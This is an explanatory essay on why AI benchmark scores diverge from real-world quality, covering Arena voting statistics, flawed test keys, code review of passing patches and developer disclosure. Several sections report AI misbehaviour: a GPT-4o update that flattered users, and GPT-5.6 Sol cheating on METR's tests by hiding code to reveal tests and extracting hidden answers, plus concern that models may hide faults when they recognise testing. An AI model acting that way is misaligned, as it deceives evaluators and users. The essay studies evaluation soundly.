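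| Benchmark | Tasks | Still valid in every run |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 |
| SWEfficiency | 498 | 411 |

For most SWE-Perf tasks, even the official solution didn't reliably pass as an improvement. The scoring rules also matter. Eight agents appear in the public rankings of both GSO and SWEfficiency, and the two rankings order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. On SWEfficiency, the ten tasks with the smallest speed-ups, about 2% of the benchmark, carry 59% to 83% of the weight in an agent's score.

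Expert-written benchmarks have errors too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to fix errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier went from 50 problems at its launch in 2025 to 43 in the new version, so scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable.

Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time because they barely lower weak models' scores. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that can solve 5% of the problems loses half a percentage point, while a model that can solve 95% loses 9.5 points. About two-thirds of the stronger model's answers that are marked wrong are then actually correct.

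## Where scores part from quality in use

A benchmark with sound tests and no leaked questions can still measure something other than what users need. Checking for this requires comparing a model's scores with what people saw when they used it. Some gaps between the two come from poor measurement, and others arise because a good answer or a working program is only one step towards what the user wants.

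### A chat update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by that Sunday, when it changed the model's instructions, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

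OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

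In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. OpenAI launched the update because these signals were positive, despite the testers' doubts, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences correctly. Suppose ChatGPT tells our nervous speaker that they are a natural and don't need to practise. They might click thumbs-up tonight, before they give the presentation tomorrow. A larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely without showing whether the advice helped.

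The A/B test was also partly circular, because the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI also uses as a metric in its A/B tests. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published neither the A/B results nor a measure of how much sycophancy rose, so outsiders can't tell how far the test results differed from the model's quality in use.

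OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. Expert testers are more useful for faults that nobody has thought to test for, but their doubts are hard to weigh without knowing how often they also doubted updates that turned out fine.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, fits the Bradley-Terry formula to its users' votes, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. On its scale,

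P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

On Arena, voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time when it leads by 100 points, and 51.4% of the time when it leads by 10. The order of the top models can therefore depend on very slight preferences. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the ranking at the top. This is a worst case, since the researchers looked for the most influential votes, but it shows that the top models were nearly tied. Arena now reports the range of ranks that each model's confidence interval allows.

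Human voters have biases too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded two in a new kind of comparison that starts mid-conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier answers. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression, much as AlpacaEval does for length.

### Why the best of several equal variants scores too high

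*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants on Arena and published a score for only one. It counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because every score contains some luck.

Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven Arena points. With 1,000 votes, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Arena points. The expected inflation is

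standard error × average highest value of N draws from a standard bell curve

For ten variants, the average highest value is 1.54, so the inflation is about 17 points. The table gives the result for other numbers of variants and votes.

| Equal variants tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
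| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the expected noise, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained several places.

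The dispute is mostly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the random error with 1,000 votes. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point gain is close to the 14 points in the table and would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. New votes shrink the inflation further, to a third of its original size if the chosen variant starts with 1,000 votes and receives another 2,000 after release.

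In practice, developers test variants that differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models scoring between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena voters want what other users need. Otherwise, private testing helps a developer find the variant that best suits Arena voters rather than other users. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped over the incentive to do this.

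Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants of a model. If a model was tested this way before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule addresses scores that are high by chance, but developers can still gain an advantage by tailoring a model to Arena voters.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

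In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena with a score of 1417. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which wasn't the model Meta had released. Willison says in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he missed this at first.

The released version ranked 32nd a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised that version for human preference.

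Much of the 30-place gap arose because voters graded a different model from the one the public received. Arena's correction for length and formatting moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so those features probably don't explain most of the gap. Tone may explain some of it, and the two versions may also have differed in substance. The ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly the same score.

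### How well benchmarks predict votes

Benchmarks can predict Arena votes well. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena and Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between Arena and AlpacaEval after correcting for length. A developer choosing between a strong model and a much weaker one can safely use either benchmark.

These correlations are less useful for choosing between similar models, which developers often have to do. If the scatter is the same at every level, a correlation of 0.986 across all models falls to about 0.76 among models whose scores vary a fifth as much, and to about 0.51 among those whose scores vary a tenth as much.

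A high correlation can also break down once developers train for the benchmark. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning set from zero to 70%, the model's Arena-Hard win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the model's Arena score would have risen. But it shows that a developer can raise a benchmark score substantially without a matching improvement elsewhere.

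Even a perfect correlation with votes would leave open whether the answers helped. The GPT-4o update also appealed to the users who tried it.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

In programming, researchers can compare a benchmark score with whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

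The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. This narrowed the average gap between the models' test pass rates and their approval rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

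Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests aren't designed to measure. In both cases, the benchmark score overstates how often the model produces a usable patch.

The size of the gap depends on METR's setup. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems, and METR doesn't claim that the models lack the ability. The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the old human patches, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

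OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests can also be too strict. But in METR's small check of patches that failed the tests, maintainers accepted a patch for only 1 of 27 issues.

METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

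### More code but few more releases

Code that passes review still has to become part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

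| Measure of activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output because a model can write long code where short code would do. The drop from commits to releases is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code can do little to replace this human work. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights,

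output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If human work stays at 1, increasing code from 1 to 2.8 raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. On this account, even a coding benchmark that measures the model's ability perfectly could be a poor guide to how many more releases to expect.

This gap therefore seems to come mainly from a bottleneck outside the model. But METR's results suggest that some AI-written code is hard to review, and if so, part of the delay comes from the model. Demirer and colleagues could measure software quality only indirectly, and their data doesn't cover software that companies use internally.

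In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The data aren't enough to tell whether the apps are poor or users need more time to find them.

The same study provides good evidence that better models make a difference in practice. The effect on commits grew from 40% with autocomplete to 140% when interactive agents were added and 180% when autonomous ones were added, and changes in the effect followed the timing of major model launches. In METR's early-2025 trial, by contrast, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

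Estimates of AI's overall effect on code contributions vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses data on 160,000 developers to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US and raised code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% figure averages over light and heavy use, while Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on developers who adopted particular tools.

### Three scores from one set of attempts

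A score can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR bases task length on how long human experts take, then fits a curve relating the model's success to task length.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate varied enormously with the scoring rule:

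| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, Sol's time horizon is more than 20 times as long.

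Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the 50% figure is too high, because most of the discarded attempts would have been failures.

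METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for predicting quality in use, because a program that passes by copying a hidden answer is useless to someone who needs working software. The rule may still underestimate what the model could do without cheating. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in its tests may differ from the rate in ordinary work.

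### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but gives no rate at which the model recognised tests. Such a rate wouldn't be enough to correct a score anyway. The evaluator would also need to know how the model's behaviour changes:

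measured misconduct = r × misconduct when it recognises a test + (1 − r) × misconduct otherwise

If a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and in 10% of other cases, the misconduct rate measured by the evaluation will be 2.8%. If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the share of tests it recognises has no effect on the measured rate.

Sol cheated openly, so awareness of the evaluation evidently didn't stop it. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to hide them. A lower cheating rate could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that its cheating is harder to detect.

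One alternative is to observe models doing real work. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by what happens in users' sessions, such as whether people download the files, retry or express disapproval. In October, it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. These sessions may give models fewer cues that they are being tested, although Arena's users have chosen to work on an evaluation site.

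Measures taken from real use can be misleading too. Arena's original score for steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. By that measure, a careless model that makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16 would score 80%, while a careful model that makes 2 and fixes one would score 50%. In September 2026, Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so models also get credit for getting things right the first time.

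## What developers disclose about data and evaluation

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can only infer, such as who labelled the preference data, which benchmarks guided training, and how much a score changes when they repeat a test. They publish some of this in technical reports, but the amount varies widely.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 describes a model whose training data anyone can download. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* documents the post-training of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) cover models that DeepSeek and NVIDIA, respectively, built themselves.

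| Report | Preference data | Human share | A setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 260,000 released pairs | Open to checking, since the pairs are public | The first search for test questions mishandled two benchmarks |
| *Rufus-Air* | A public reward model and public prompts | No new human labels | Some prompt sets made other skills worse |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubrics, with the policy itself as grader | A "minimal set", with no number | Undoing unstable training steps didn't stop the instability from returning |
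| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | "Newly collected preference data" | Not given in the account of preference training | Some scores peaked early in distillation and then fell |

Because Ai2 released its data, Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of Olmo 3's 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts for reworded test questions. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose developer keeps the data private.

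### Searches for test questions

Amazon's team describes its decontamination in unusual detail. It took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and dropped any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from one question. For mathematics and science tests, it also checked every eight-word phrase and used a second model to find training examples with a similar meaning, which the team then read. The full phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs, and the search by meaning found 42 more that the phrase search had missed.

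The team removed 4,187 of about 9 million examples. Of these, 3,321 came from a single synthetic dataset that overlapped with Terminal-Bench. The team kept 11,874 examples that matched SWE-bench because it traced the matches to generic testing code. It published this decision, so others can dispute it.

Ai2 concentrated its search for test questions on midtraining, a late phase of pretraining, because earlier studies suggest that models memorise most near the end. If Kocyigit and Yildirim are right that post-training can revive the effect of an earlier leak, this search could miss leaks that matter. DeepSeek's chapters on training and evaluation don't describe a search for test questions, although the company may have done one.

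### How large a gap has to be

Reasoning models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. While developing Olmo 3, Ai2 ran its benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, gives the resulting standard deviations (σ). If the noise in two runs is independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. To be significant at the usual 95% level, a gap must therefore exceed

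1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ

| Benchmark | Standard deviation, in points | Gap needed between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| AIME 24, average of 32 attempts | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 attempts | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |

Lambert's rule of thumb is that a one-point gap between the scores in two press releases is noise. This is too lenient for GPQA, where even a four-point gap between single runs could be chance. Averaging k runs of each model divides the gap needed to confirm a lead by √k, so confirming a one-point lead on GPQA would take 17 runs per model.

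These thresholds are approximate. Lambert's description leaves it unclear whether Ai2 averaged the models' variances or their standard deviations. If Ai2 averaged standard deviations from only three runs, the figures are about 11% too low and the threshold for GPQA is 4.6 points.

The thresholds also cover only repeated tests of a finished model on the same questions. GPQA Diamond, the version Amazon used, has 198 questions. If two models get different results on 40 of them, one must lead by at least 14 questions, or 7.1 percentage points, before we can conclude that it is better at questions of this kind. A comparison of training methods also has to allow for differences between training runs.

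DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 points between its base models as ties. This threshold is low even if the models' answers involve little randomness. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.6 points and counts as a difference. DeepSeek also reports that its model scored 67% on a private test of 30 coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70%, a difference of one task.

Amazon's team found that two runs of AIME 25 on the same model differed by 4.6 points, even with eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. Another intermediate model has a GPQA score of 71.1 in one table and 73.4 in another. The team notes the discrepancy but relies on the higher score for its claim that later stages preserved the gains in reasoning.

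Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because test settings differ and repeating a test doesn't remove the resulting differences in scores. *Rufus-Air* lists three published AIME 25 scores for the same Qwen3.5 model: 92.9, 90.4 and 89.5. In a test of customer-service agents, changing the model that plays the customer changed a score by up to 23.7 points. Lambert cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2 in which GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points when it had three to five times as much time.

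### Negative results from a reward-model stage

Rufus-Air's last training stage uses a public reward model from Skywork. The team considered prompts from three human preference datasets and reports three negative findings:

- Training on all the prompts in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset noticeably harmed other skills, especially coding and instruction following. The team then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, which cut the set from 112,052 to 75,815.
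- HelpSteer3 has more varied prompts, but reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model couldn't score answers to these prompts reliably.
- Prompts with complex instructions or agent tasks were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

Before training, the reward model had looked well suited to HelpSteer3. When the team had it score the existing answers, the preferred answers scored on average 6.7 points higher than the rejected ones for HelpSteer3, and 4.2 points higher for the Anthropic data. Yet the Anthropic prompts worked better in training. Like its benchmark scores, a reward model's success on pairs of existing answers may be a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

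It is less clear why filtering the Anthropic data helped. The team filtered the data by its recorded answers but used only the prompts in training. A degenerate answer may be a sign of a broken prompt, but the team didn't test this.

After training on the filtered prompts, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The team gives no scores for the failed runs, so readers can't tell how much performance suffered or whether the difference exceeded the noise. Even so, a short description of a failure can save another team from repeating it, and developers seldom publish one.

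### What stands in the way of outside checks

Lambert says that a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and that contracts often bar the buyer from releasing some of the data. He also says that vendors have limited supply and favour well-known companies and those with large budgets. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of open human preference data with a published method. His account is based on his experience of buying such data, and he gives no figure for how many contracts restrict release.

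Developers also rarely publish the instructions they give labellers. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions and the labels, outsiders can't check whether a model learned what its developer asked labellers to reward. Suppose the instructions favour a concrete plan over reassurance, but the finished model only reassures our nervous speaker. The labellers may have ignored the instructions, or they may have followed them and training failed to teach the model that preference. Outsiders can spot the failure by checking the model against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, but they can't find the cause. An auditor with access could have new labellers apply the instructions to a sample of the old pairs, then compare their choices with the original labels and the model's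 behaviour.

Evaluation has become expensive too. Lambert puts an in-depth run of a modern suite of agent tests at more than $100,000, a figure he credits to Florian Brand. Individual tests can cost much less: Amazon's team estimates that running the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, once costs a few hundred dollars in search and page-reading fees, excluding computing. But repeating Ai2's noise measurement with a $100,000 suite would take 42 runs and cost $4.2 million. Lambert suspects that agent tests are noisier than the ones Ai2 measured. Because measuring that noise is so expensive, developers may know less about it in agent tests, which now matter most to them, than in other tests.

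Developers can also tune a model on public benchmarks without saying so. According to Lambert, laboratories work to improve about 50 priority evaluations, report a selection of public benchmarks, and never disclose which ones they held out. This is an informed insider's judgement that outsiders can't verify. Ai2 is an exception because, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it named a set of benchmarks that it had kept out of development decisions and urged other developers to do the same. It found that most gains carried over to those benchmarks.

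Amazon and NVIDIA name some of the benchmarks they used in development. Amazon tuned its reasoning stage on GPQA and kept the coding model checkpoint that scored highest on LiveCodeBench. NVIDIA used three benchmarks to help choose a version of one of its vision teacher models. Picking the best of several versions inflates the score slightly, as it does with private variants on Arena, but readers who know about the choice can allow for it.

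Developers have good reasons to keep some data private. A private test stays useful because nobody else can train on its questions. DeepSeek says it built its own because standard benchmarks often miss what users experience. Prompts from real users can contain personal information, and detailed instructions for handling dangerous requests might help someone get around a model's refusals. A company that has spent millions on data also has an obvious reason not to give it to competitors. But these reasons hardly apply to the standard deviation of three runs or a list of held-out benchmarks, and the number of human labels would reveal little about what those labels contain.

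### Whether human data is still an advantage

The claim that human preference data remains a competitive advantage comes mainly from Lambert, who reports that the leading laboratories treat it as one. Their willingness to pay for it shows only that they expect it to help. Lambert also notes that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of launching a service that lets companies test models on people. That revenue is evidence of demand for human judgement in evaluation rather than in training.

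For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models, which need extensive human labelling, with the policy model itself, which grades its own answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's answering and grading together. DeepSeek says this achieves superior performance with few human labels, but its description of the method doesn't compare it with conventional reward models. Because the same model writes and grades the answers, it is likely to have the same blind spots in both roles. DeepSeek still used people to compare its model with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks, saying that automated measures usually miss what makes such work good.

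The Rufus-Air team bought no new labels, and its model scored 89.1% on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts, compared with 74.5% for NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron 3 Super. On creative writing, Rufus-Air scored 53.0% and Nemotron 61.5%. An AI judge decided both results. The recipe still relied on some human feedback, since people helped curate the preference data used to train Skywork's reward model.

NVIDIA collected new preference data for Nemotron 3.5 even though cheap AI labels were available. In its account of preference training, the company doesn't say who labelled the data or how much the data improved the model.

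No public experiment compares fresh human and AI labels at the leading laboratories' scale, so how much human data adds there remains an open question. The laboratories' silence isn't evidence either way, because a company has no reason to prove to competitors that its human data works well, or to save them money by disclosing that it adds little.
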